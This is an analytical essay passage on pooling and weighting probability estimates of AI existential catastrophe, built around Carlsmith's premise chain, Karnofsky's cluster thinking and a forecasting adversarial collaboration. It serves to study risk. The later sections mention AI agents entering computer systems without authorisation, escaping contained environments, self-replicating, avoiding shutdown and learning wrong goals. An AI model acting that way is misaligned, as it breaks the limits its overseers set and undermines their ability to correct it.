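
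Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate may already partly reflect his general doubts, so adjusting it towards a sceptical prior could count those doubts twice.

#### The assumptions about error

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, unbiased and normal, and each assumption is doubtful here.

If the chain and the direct estimate share errors, together they should get less weight than two independent measurements. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, and all the standard errors are still equal. The pair should then get only slightly more weight than one measurement, and the combined estimate falls from 4.9% to 3.5%. This is why GiveWell puts more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

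A premise chain's product is biased low because it leaves out whole routes to catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks those routes add two percentage points to the probability should include them before adjusting the chain estimate toward the prior. The chain estimate then becomes 7.1%, and the combined estimate with equal errors rises from 2.3% to 2.7%. Using a larger standard error would not correct the bias, because it only pulls the combined estimate closer to the prior.

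The assumption of normal errors matters most when the estimate is far from the prior. Karnofsky considers someone who claims that an action has a huge value X, with an error about as large as X. If the prior has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so larger claims count for less. He contrasts this with giving the claim a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves a value of 0.0001 × X, growing without limit as X increases. He thinks people who apply such a discount are not nearly cautious enough, even though they feel cautious.

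Karnofsky objected that *Probing the Improbable* used the kind of discount he was criticising. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper, replied in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, just as they should expect someone who scores 150 on an IQ test to score somewhat lower on a second test. But he denied that the prior is normally distributed in cases like a mugger's extravagant promise or the disasters in his paper.

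The dispute is about how surprising it would be for an extreme claim to be correct. If the prior in a Bayesian adjustment is a bell curve, values far from its centre are so improbable that a rough estimate can hardly make them credible. A linear pool reserves a fixed probability for the claim being right, however far it is from the other estimates. The two approaches give similar results for estimates of 1% and 5.1%, but with a prior of 0.01% and a chain estimate of 50%, a Bayesian adjustment with equal errors gives about 1%, while an equal linear pool gives 25%. Someone who thinks AI could be quite unlike anything in the reference class has reason to doubt that the prior should be a bell curve.

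Converting the adjusted log-odds back into a probability causes a further problem, because they are uncertain. Log-odds of −3.76 correspond to 2.3%. But if the right figure were equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower, the probability would be either 14.7% or 0.3%, and the credence to use would be their average, 7.5%. So 2.3% is a good summary only if little uncertainty remains after the adjustment.

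Karnofsky did not expect people to apply the formula exactly. He thinks his intuition draws on many reference classes at once, and that a prior based only on what he can name and justify may be much less accurate. He would rather state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. A forecaster with three estimates can still use the formula to work out what an intuitive answer implies. Someone who starts at 1%, sees a chain estimate of 5.1% and ends up at 4.5% is treating the chain estimate as much more precise than the prior, and can ask whether they believe that.

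### The rules side by side

The results in the table use the chain estimate of 5.1%, the direct estimate of 20% and the reference-class estimate of 1%, except that the Bayesian adjustment leaves out the direct estimate.

| Rule | What it assumes | Result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | Exactly one estimate is right, and each is equally likely to be the one | 8.7% | The highest estimate sets a floor, even if nothing supports it |
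| Log-odds pool, equal weights | Each estimate reflects evidence of similar quality, and extreme figures reflect strong evidence | 4.9% | An estimate near zero can veto the rest, and the parts of an event may not add up to the whole |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.5 | The estimates draw on different information, and the starting point is right | 1.2% away from 50%, or 10.4% away from 1% | It counts shared evidence more than once, and the starting point decides the direction |
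| Adding both updates to a 1% prior | The chain and the direct estimate are independent, and both already include the prior | 57% | It greatly exaggerates the evidence when one person made both estimates |
| Bayesian adjustment of a 1% prior | The chain's errors are independent of the prior's, unbiased and normal | 2.3% with equal errors, or 1.4% if the chain's error is doubled | It discounts the chain twice if its credences already reflect the prior, and it nearly ignores a correct estimate that is far from the prior and has a large error |

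## How much weight each estimate should get

The pooling examples used equal weights to keep the arithmetic simple, but a forecaster needs a better reason to weight the estimates equally. When statisticians have data, they use it to calculate the weights. Their two main methods don't work for AI catastrophe, so the forecaster has to judge how robust each estimate is and how much the estimates repeat one another.

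### Weights from past predictions

*Bayesian model averaging* starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data that followed. Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the weights:

weight of Mₖ = P(Mₖ) × P(data | Mₖ) / (the sum of this product over all the models).

Suppose two weather models start with equal weights. The first gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and the second gives 40%. If it rains, the first model's weight rises to two thirds.

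Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give an example in which none is. They draw numbers from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and their eight candidate models are bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the numbers accumulate, the method gives almost all the weight to the curve centred on 3, because it is the nearest. After 100 numbers with an average of exactly 3.4, that curve has about 22,000 times the weight of the one centred on 4. Both curves are wrong, and a mixture of them would predict better than either alone.

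*Stacking* finds such a mixture. The statistician leaves out one observation at a time, has each model predict it from the others, and then chooses the weights that would have given the best combined predictions of the left-out observations. Stacking doesn't require any of the models to be true. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) offers it as an alternative to Bayesian model averaging in the social sciences, where a major assumption of model averaging can limit that method's usefulness. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also cites work in which stacking was more robust than model averaging.

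Neither Bayesian model averaging nor stacking can set weights for estimates of AI catastrophe, because there are no resolved cases. Without data, Bayesian model averaging returns the forecaster's prior weights, and every set of weights does equally well in stacking. Economists do have data. *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, accepts that no economic model is right but points out that comparing predictions with events shows which are worse.

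One resolved case would hardly help us set the weights. In the running example, the probability of catastrophe is 5.1% from the premise chain, 20% from the direct estimate and 1% from the reference class, so the survival probabilities are 94.9%, 80% and 99%. If we learned that another civilisation much like ours had built advanced AI and survived, Bayesian model averaging would change equal weights to about 35%, 29% and 36%. Stacking would put all the weight on the reference class, because its survival probability is the highest, but Yao and colleagues warn that stacking is unstable in very small samples.

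The assumption that one of the models is true would probably fail here too, since none of the three estimates is likely to be exactly right. Data from other subjects could help a little. If many people had made both premise-chain and direct estimates on questions that were later settled, a forecaster could use stacking to find the weights that would have predicted those answers best. The forecaster would still have to assume that the same weights suited AI catastrophe.

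### Weighting by robustness

Karnofsky's 2014 GiveWell essay on sequence thinking and cluster thinking offers a way to set weights without a track record. Sequence thinking means building one model, making a best guess at each question in it and accepting the conclusion. Cluster thinking means looking at the matter from several perspectives and limiting the influence of each according to how robust it is.

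Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. She cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is so speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other doubts, which together divide it by 8,000. But the value of colonising space can be so large that the space charity still comes out ahead. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one weak point in favour of the space charity. She chooses the vaccination charity because it is better run, has more expert support and belongs to a class of charities with a better record.

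This method limits how much weight an uncertain argument can get. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. He often adds what he calls *regression to normality*, which means that the stranger an argument's practical implications are, the more robust it has to be before he takes it seriously.

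#### His arguments for the cap

One wrong probability can make the result of a long chain badly wrong. Karnofsky cites an example in which the economist Robin Hanson multiplied the probabilities of ten propositions, each 50% to 80%, to decide whether to sign up for cryonics. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the product is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. When several perspectives are combined, a mistake in one of them has less effect on the result.

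He also argues that successful forecasters work this way. Systems that predict elections or markets combine several models so that no single one dominates. If one model's estimate differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the designers would suspect a coding error before they believed the estimate.

Another argument is that people who know their judgment is impaired should set a fixed limit on how much a strange argument can count, because they would use the same impaired judgment to choose a discount. For example, someone who is drunk and has just found a clever reason to jump from a height is safer with a fixed limit than with a discount chosen while drunk. Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone needs some of this caution, and that an amateur with a theory about a share price needs a lot of it.

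Finally, he expects much of the effect of any action to come from things nobody has thought of. Expert opinion and past experience may still reflect some of those things.

These arguments are about choosing well between actions. Karnofsky says that cluster thinking can lead to a good decision without settling what anyone should believe, and in his example the cluster thinker never works out how likely space colonisation is. In a more formal companion piece, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he applies the approach to the expected value of actions and recommends against using it to adjust the probabilities inside a model. Using it to weight three estimates of one probability therefore extends his view. The arguments about single mistakes and successful forecasters seem to carry over well. The argument about impaired judgment carries over less well, because normal behaviour is a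 safe default for a drunk person, but a probability has no comparably safe default.

It is also unclear which probability counts as normal. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, AI researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment a median probability of 10%, about twice Carlsmith's product of 5.1%. Superforecasters have given much lower figures. A person who adjusts Carlsmith's figure toward the normal view could therefore raise or lower it, depending on whose opinion they consider normal.

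#### His defence of sequence thinking

Karnofsky still wants people to build chains, and he thinks the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. A chain can lead to conclusions that experience and conventional wisdom would have ruled out. Its assumptions are also explicit, so other people can attack them. He finds that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it better than cluster thinkers, who start with reasonable beliefs but improve less. He uses chains to explore and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

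He also admits that he has used the cap badly. He at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks. They looked to him like naive chains of logic, and he underestimated how much research supported them.

### What the cap costs

A linear pool is one way to cap a premise chain's influence on the combined probability. Suppose the chain has a weight of 10% and everything else the forecaster knows implies 5%. Whatever the chain's product is, the combined estimate will fall between 4.5% and 14.5%. A 10% weight does not impose this limit in a log-odds pool, where a chain estimate of one in ten billion would pull the 5% down to 0.7%.

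The cap also limits the effect of a surprising chain estimate when that estimate is right, whether it is alarming or reassuring. If the chain correctly gives 90%, the forecaster ends up at 13.5%, and even a chain estimate of 100% would add only one percentage point. If the chain correctly gives 0.01%, the forecaster ends up at 4.5%, about 450 times too high.

Robert Wiblin made this objection in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. He imagined rating a space charity when people believed only the solar system existed, and giving it the top mark of 5 out of 5 for potential impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is vastly larger, but the charity's rating doesn't change because it already has the top mark. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most.

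Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, similarly objected that several confident but minor considerations, such as rudeness or a breach of company policy, should not outweigh an uncertain chance of a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky replied that certainty only limits how much an argument can count. A moderately certain argument can count for a lot if it concerns something very important, and only extremely uncertain arguments always count for little. He did not accept that his approach does well in typical cases but worsens the average outcome.

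This reply leaves room for surprising conclusions that are true, provided that people can make the arguments for them more robust. Karnofsky says that to change his mind, people need to reduce the uncertainty in an argument, not just point out that it has no obvious flaws. For a premise chain about AI, that would mean investigating the doubtful premises or finding a separate argument that leads to a similar probability. A forecaster should then give the chain more weight. A forecaster who keeps the weight at 10% whatever anyone finds out is using the cap as an excuse to ignore the argument.

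### Several outside views

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result if there is good inside information. To choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, he would combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his usual liking for Asian food. If he then ate miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, he would adjust the resulting forecast, because he knows how the fruit works and the reviewers had not eaten any.

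He thinks an outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one, and an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and have few similar cases. His example of the second is the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades and then stopped rising around 2004 for known physical reasons. A commenter wondered whether this was hindsight. Researchers who checked for Muehlhauser found that the industry's published roadmaps, written by the people with the best inside view, had flagged the main physical problems well in advance, with accurate dates, but still gave speed targets that turned out far too high.

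AI catastrophe is a hard case for both views by this test. Nobody understands the causes well, and no past case is very similar. Muehlhauser reports that Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions about such questions. Hanson would rely on concepts that have proved useful on familiar problems, because it is too easy to invent new theories about distant things. Yudkowsky would reason about causes, but only to reach loose, qualitative conclusions.

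Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts the experiments in which the outside view gives better forecasts. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have forecast better by asking when they had finished in other years. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

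Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of self-improving AI fails this test. Hanson treated animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the growth rate, and extrapolated to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and would draw a different lesson from it. But he would mostly avoid reasoning by analogy, and he doesn't think choosing a class is a good reason to stop considering other evidence. In the comments he adds that people search selectively for a class that supports what they already believe.

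Hanson replied there that he had spent years engaging with the detailed arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He cares about how well grounded the concepts are and whether people have used them successfully before.

Yudkowsky's criticism is a good reason not to give a reference class most of the weight just because it is an outside view. It doesn't justify a weight of zero, because his preferred method gives only vague conclusions, and a forecaster who needs a number must get it another way. Forecasters can use his barrel test to compare classes. For example, if advanced AI differs from threatening inventions more than those inventions differ from one another, they can give that class less weight.

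The weights can also vary from premise to premise. A commenter on *making decisions using multiple worldviews* argues that most worldviews give strong predictions about a few things and imply little about the rest, so assigning each a single overall weight works poorly. For example, the history of technology might deserve a lot of weight on whether APS systems become feasible by 2070 and very little on whether they could permanently disempower humanity.

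### Turning a range into a weight

In his formal piece, Karnofsky measures a model's robustness by how far its answer would be likely to move if someone added what the model lacks and corrected its mistakes. The *standard deviation*, a measure of spread, expresses this likely movement. If the errors are normal and unrelated, each model's weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, as in the Bayesian adjustment. Karnofsky warns that the framework may be badly flawed.

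Carlsmith's sensitivity range of about 1% to 40% allows a rough calculation. He does not call it an interval with any particular probability, but suppose we treat it as a 90% interval. In a normal distribution, such an interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The log-odds of 1% and 40% are −4.60 and −0.41, so the standard deviation is

(−0.41 + 4.60) / 3.29 ≈ 1.3.

If we used the range over which his central estimate varied with his mood, 1% to 10%, the standard deviation would be 0.7 and the chain would get about three times as much weight. The wider range is the better choice, but it may still be too narrow because it allows for doubts about the credences and not for faults in the chain's structure. He later revised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, a change of at least 0.7 in log-odds in 13 months. Such a change is unsurprising if the standard deviation is 1.3, but one revision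 can't confirm that figure.

The table extends the calculation to the three estimates in the running example. The reference-class range is the one Freitas-Groff gives for his prior, and the direct estimate's range is invented.

| Estimate | Range treated as a 90% interval | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise chain, 5.1% | 1% to 40% | 1.27 | 30% |
| Direct estimate, 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.89 | 61% |
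| Reference class, 1% | 0.01% to 17% | 2.31 | 9% |

Pooling the log-odds with these weights gives 10.5%. The direct estimate gets most of the weight because its range is the narrowest, but a person may give a narrow range for a gut feeling because they have never examined it. Carlsmith's range is wide partly because he tested his credences. If the forecaster admits that the direct estimate could reasonably have been anything from 1% to 80%, its weight falls to 27% and the pooled estimate falls to 5.8%.

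A forecaster should check how far each estimate has moved in the past, how far it differs from those of similarly informed people, and which new facts would change it, rather than take its stated range at face value. A direct estimate that nobody can explain should usually get a wide range, since nobody can check what would change it.

The formula also assumes that the truth lies somewhere among the estimates. Beckstead gave an example in which one model puts a value at 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another puts it at 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula gives 1,089. He found this absurd because the second model practically rules out anything near 1,000, while Karnofsky defended it because the first model is much more precise. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, said that when two models with such small standard deviations differ so much, one of them must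 be badly wrong. The ranges here overlap, so the problem is mild. It would be serious for a forecaster who was confident in both a premise-chain estimate of 95% and a reference-class estimate of 0.01%.

### Estimates that repeat each other

Adding an estimate to a pool doesn't always add information. Cotton-Barratt considered a forecaster who has two models, notices a slight variation on the first, and averages all three. With equal weights, a log-odds pool of the 5.1% chain and the 1% reference class gives 2.3%. Adding a reworded copy of the chain, also at 5.1%, raises the pool to 3.0%, although the copy contains no new evidence. Carlsmith's three-premise version of his argument would be such a copy. The simplest remedy is to divide the original chain's weight between the two versions.

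Bayesian model averaging has the same weakness, even when data are available. Yao and colleagues show this by adding more and more copies of the curve centred on 4 to their list. If 15 numbers average 3.4, the curve centred on 3 gets about 4.5 times the weight of the one centred on 4, so five copies of the one centred on 4 would together outweigh it. In theory, copies don't change the mixture that stacking finds.

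A direct estimate that someone makes after reading the chain can also be nearly a copy of the chain's estimate. If a person reads Carlsmith's report and then says 6%, most of that figure may come from the report, and treating it as independent would count much of the same evidence twice. The estimate still adds something if the person knows about AI and moved away from the report's 5.1% for reasons of their own, so the forecaster needs to know those reasons as well as the number.

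A premise-chain estimate may also already reflect the reference class. Carlsmith had tried to include his outside-view doubts in his credences. Suppose he would have reached 8% without them. In log-odds, his 5.1% would then already give about 22% weight to a reference-class estimate of 1%. Pooling the 5.1% equally with that same 1% would raise the reference class's total weight to 61% and give 2.3%, whereas pooling the unadjusted 8% equally with 1% would give 2.9%. The best remedy is to ask the author for the unadjusted figure. If that is impossible, the reader can compensate by giving the reference class less weight.

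#### The best weights for two correlated estimates

In a later comment, Colin Rust gave the formula for weights that minimise the variance of a combined estimate when the errors are correlated. It requires unbiased estimates with finite variances, but the errors don't have to be normal. For two estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂ and correlation r between their errors, the weight on the first is

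w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂),

and the second gets 1 − w₁. To derive this, one writes out the variance of the weighted average,

w₁²s₁² + (1 − w₁)²s₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁) r s₁s₂,

and finds the w₁ at which it stops falling.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard error in log-odds is 1 for the chain and 2 for the direct estimate. The last column combines the chain's estimate of 5.1% with the direct estimate of 20%.

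| Correlation | Weight on the chain | Weight on the direct estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 108% | −8% | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 133% | −33% | 3.1% |

Above a correlation of 0.5, the noisier estimate gets a negative weight, so a direct estimate of 20% pulls the combined estimate below the chain's 5.1%. This can make sense if the same mistake affects both estimates but affects the direct one more, because a direct estimate above the chain's then suggests that the mistake has pushed both up. But a negative weight is hard to defend when the correlation and both standard errors are guesses.

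If the forecaster's guesses are correct, the formula's weights are only slightly better than using the chain alone. At a correlation of 0.6, they give a combined standard error of 0.99, compared with 1 for the chain alone and 1.36 for equal weights. If the forecaster has swapped the two standard errors and the chain is really the noisier estimate, the formula's weights give 2.11, while equal weights still give 1.36. The formula has a lower average squared error than equal weights only if the forecaster is more than 75% sure which estimate is noisier.

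Few people know enough about the reliability of a premise-chain estimate and a direct estimate of AI catastrophe to calculate precise weights for them, so roughly equal weights are often safer. An estimate should get less weight if it is plainly a copy of another or comes from someone who has barely considered the question. No estimate should get a negative weight, a rule Yao and colleagues also follow when they fit weights to data.

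### Collecting the estimates

Preventing overlap is much easier than correcting for it afterwards. The forecaster should first write down one definition of the event, with a deadline, for all three estimates. They should then make the direct estimate before multiplying the premise probabilities, since the result could anchor it, and record a range and a few lines on what seemed to matter most.

Someone who has not seen the direct estimate should then build the premise chain. If only one person is available, they can wait several weeks before building it, write down a credence and reasons for each premise, and multiply the credences only once all of them are fixed. Whoever builds the chain should also leave out general outside-view doubts, or record how much those doubts changed each credence, so that nobody adjusts for them again when pooling the estimates.

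Before calculating any frequencies, the forecaster should choose the reference classes and decide what counts as a case, which period the figure covers and how much weight each class will get. Otherwise they could pick whichever list of threatening inventions gives the answer they like. For well-known cases such as the extinction of large animals after humans arrived, the forecaster already knows roughly what the answer will be, so it would help to have someone with no stake in the result write the rules for inclusion.

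The forecaster should also choose the overall weights before calculating the combined result, and give a reason for each. These reasons will rarely support one exact set of weights, so the forecaster should report the result for several sets. The table shows these results for the running example.

| Chain / direct / reference class | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.7% | 4.9% |
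| 60% / 20% / 20% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

The results range from 2.6% to 13.2%, a factor of five, although they all combine the same three estimates. Publishing those estimates alongside the table lets readers apply their own weights and see that moving weight between the direct estimate and the reference class changes the result far more than moving it towards the chain, whose 5.1% lies between the other two.

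## Revising and using a combined estimate

New evidence can change a combined estimate by changing the individual estimates, the weights on them, or both.

### Moving the estimates and moving the weights

Suppose we learn that Carlsmith's first two premises are true, so developers can afford to build APS systems and have strong incentives to do it. His credences of 65% and 80% both become 100%, and the product of the other four is

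0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

The chain's estimate has nearly doubled from 5.1%, although we have learned nothing about alignment or about how the world responds to failures.

The weights in a linear pool can be updated as in Bayesian model averaging, which shifts weight towards whichever estimate gave the observed event a higher probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a weight of 0.6 to a premise chain and 0.4 to a direct estimate. If the chain implied a 20% chance of some event, the direct estimate implied 50%, and the event happens, the chain's weight falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.20), or 0.375.

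One event can do both. In the table, the same event also raises the chain's estimate of catastrophe from 5.1% to 8% and the direct estimate from 20% to 25%.

| What the forecaster updates | Weights (chain / direct) | Estimates (chain / direct) | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.1% / 20% | 11.1% |
| Only the estimates | 0.6 / 0.4 | 8% / 25% | 14.8% |
| Only the weights | 0.375 / 0.625 | 5.1% / 20% | 14.4% |
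| Both | 0.375 / 0.625 | 8% / 25% | 18.6% |

Updating the weights requires predictions that few people write down. A chain of premises about 2070 contains no probability for an event next year, and someone who gave a direct estimate of 20% probably never considered such an event. Filling in these probabilities afterwards is risky, because events look more predictable once they have happened. A forecaster should therefore choose a few near-term events when first combining the estimates, and record how likely each event would be if a given estimate were correct.

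In a log-odds pool whose weights express robustness, the forecaster instead has to judge again how robust each estimate looks after the event.

### Carlsmith's later figures

People often revise their overall estimate without revising the probabilities they gave to the individual premises. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not update his six credences, which still multiply to about 5%.

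Several changes of mind could explain the new figure. Raising premise 3 alone from 40% to 78% would bring the product to 10%. So would raising each of the first five credences by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. Some of the increase might also come from outside the chain, since the note covers any existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, including one where a premise is false. A critic of the new figure can't tell which of these to argue against.

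In 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate directly, replacing the 5.1% he had calculated from the premise chain. Each step of that calculation still has reasons behind it, but anyone who pools the 5.1% as his current view is using an outdated number.

Carlsmith (2023) announced a version of the report less than half as long, for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In the conclusion he quoted, he again gives a probability "greater than 10%", but for the slightly different event of permanent, involuntary disempowerment within his lifetime instead of by 2070. This estimate does not include the further judgment that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

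Carlsmith's premises have lasted better than the credences. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same six premises, taken from the version of Carlsmith's report published in 2025. But he treats them as unconditional claims, while Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it. Someone who assigned probabilities to Thorstad's versions could not simply multiply them.

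Carlsmith explained in his May 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* what had been wrong with his 5% estimate. The chain helped him see that, since he had put 65% on APS systems by 2070, the 5% implied about a 92% chance that things would go well if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

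### Updating before the evidence arrives

The essay's main point is that people should take foreseeable evidence into account now. A coherent person's current credence equals the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In Carlsmith's example, someone gives an 80% chance that a coming AI model will be alarmingly capable. They would put 50% on catastrophe if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence today should be

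0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a highly capable AI model will likely be built but pictures it only vaguely. They might put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if the model is built, and so at 18% overall. When the model appears, their estimate jumps to 50%, even though they had thought its arrival likely.

People can still foresee the likely direction of an update. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election expects the newspaper to make them more confident. A 1% chance of a very large fall in confidence balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

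The averaging rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. If someone at probability p has a chance q of later reaching x times p, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average. The average is p, so q can't exceed 1/x. Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. The same limit applies to the probability of no catastrophe, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

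Some people who think catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, a passenger in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%, but they think there is an 80% chance that they will soon learn of the waterfall and put the risk at 10%.

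His own six premises have this structure. His probabilities imply a 52% chance that the first two are both true. If they turn out to be, the product will rise to 9.9%, and otherwise it will fall to zero. The probability-weighted average of those two outcomes is 5.1%, so a rise to 9.9% for this reason would not be a sign of an earlier mistake. A rise to 30% would need evidence about the later premises as well.

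This reasoning assumes that the later credence deserves trust. Carlsmith's counterexample is a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will feel more likely after takeoff but should not raise the estimate beforehand. He tends to trust his later self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call.

He also warns against sticking to an old estimate for the sake of consistency. By the 1/x rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had at most a 50% chance of doubling. It more than doubled soon afterwards, and he isn't sure that the evidence in between justified this. He may have been wrong at the start, and if so, he thinks it best to admit it and move on. The rule is also a poor test of numbers that people invent on demand. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰, without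 having learned anything in between or held any real expectations about future evidence.

### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to find foreseeable evidence that would narrow the disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

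The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject) and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

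| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its estimates. In log-odds it shrank by only 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

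Participants also proposed *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates, most of which would have answers by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned participants would be reassured if it didn't. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points.

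The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes, which makes sense because the groups already agreed about much of this. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

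They disagreed far more about what would follow and when. The median date by which participants expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Their median probabilities for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years were 40% and 30%. Evidence from before 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement about the following centuries.

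The groups also differed over how much weight to give a premise chain. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. A commenter on the project asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. A further comment treated the sceptics' refusal to change their minds as strong evidence against the argument, because they had good forecasting records and little to lose by changing them. The refusal is some evidence, but the organisers had chosen people who already disagreed strongly. It would be stronger evidence if randomly chosen superforecasters had spent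 80 hours on the arguments and still put the probability at 0.1%.

The most useful questions for anyone pooling the two groups' estimates are those on which the groups' forecasts differ, because the answers will shift weight from one group to the other. But, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 even if its forecasts for 2030 were right.

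### Two developments in 2026

By 2026, AI capabilities were growing faster than a few years earlier, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered real computer systems without authorisation. These two developments affect different parts of Carlsmith's chain.

Faster growth mainly supports premise 1, that APS systems become feasible by 2070. It also gives some support to premise 2 if the new systems are useful because they can plan and act. With the other premises unchanged, raising premise 1 from 65% to 95% increases the product from 5.1% to 7.5%, and even certainty about both premises would increase it only to 9.9%.

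Growth can raise the estimate further by making APS systems arrive sooner. Carlsmith, explaining his 40% on premise 3, remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. Suppose, to use invented figures, that his 40% averaged 60% if the systems come early, which had a one in three chance, and 30% if they come late. Someone who becomes sure the systems will come early should use 60%. If the first two premises are also certain, the product is 14.8%.

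The break-ins are more relevant to premises 3 and 4, which concern the difficulty of alignment and the damage from misaligned systems. Carlsmith's examples of *warning shots*, early failures in systems still weak enough to correct, include breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. He regards warning shots as important evidence about how well current alignment techniques work. But an incident is weaker evidence of a problem with an agent's objectives if the agent broke in because someone had told it to, or because a badly configured test gave it real targets.

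Thorstad's paper gives a reason not to overstate this evidence. He accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys instead collected keys and ignored the chests. But he says no known example comes close to a system willing to disempower humanity for its goals, which the argument for catastrophe requires. He compares this with the pursuit of money. Most people pursue it, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over the world. In this comparison, an agent that breaks into a company's computers is closer to the bank robber than to the person seeking control over the world.

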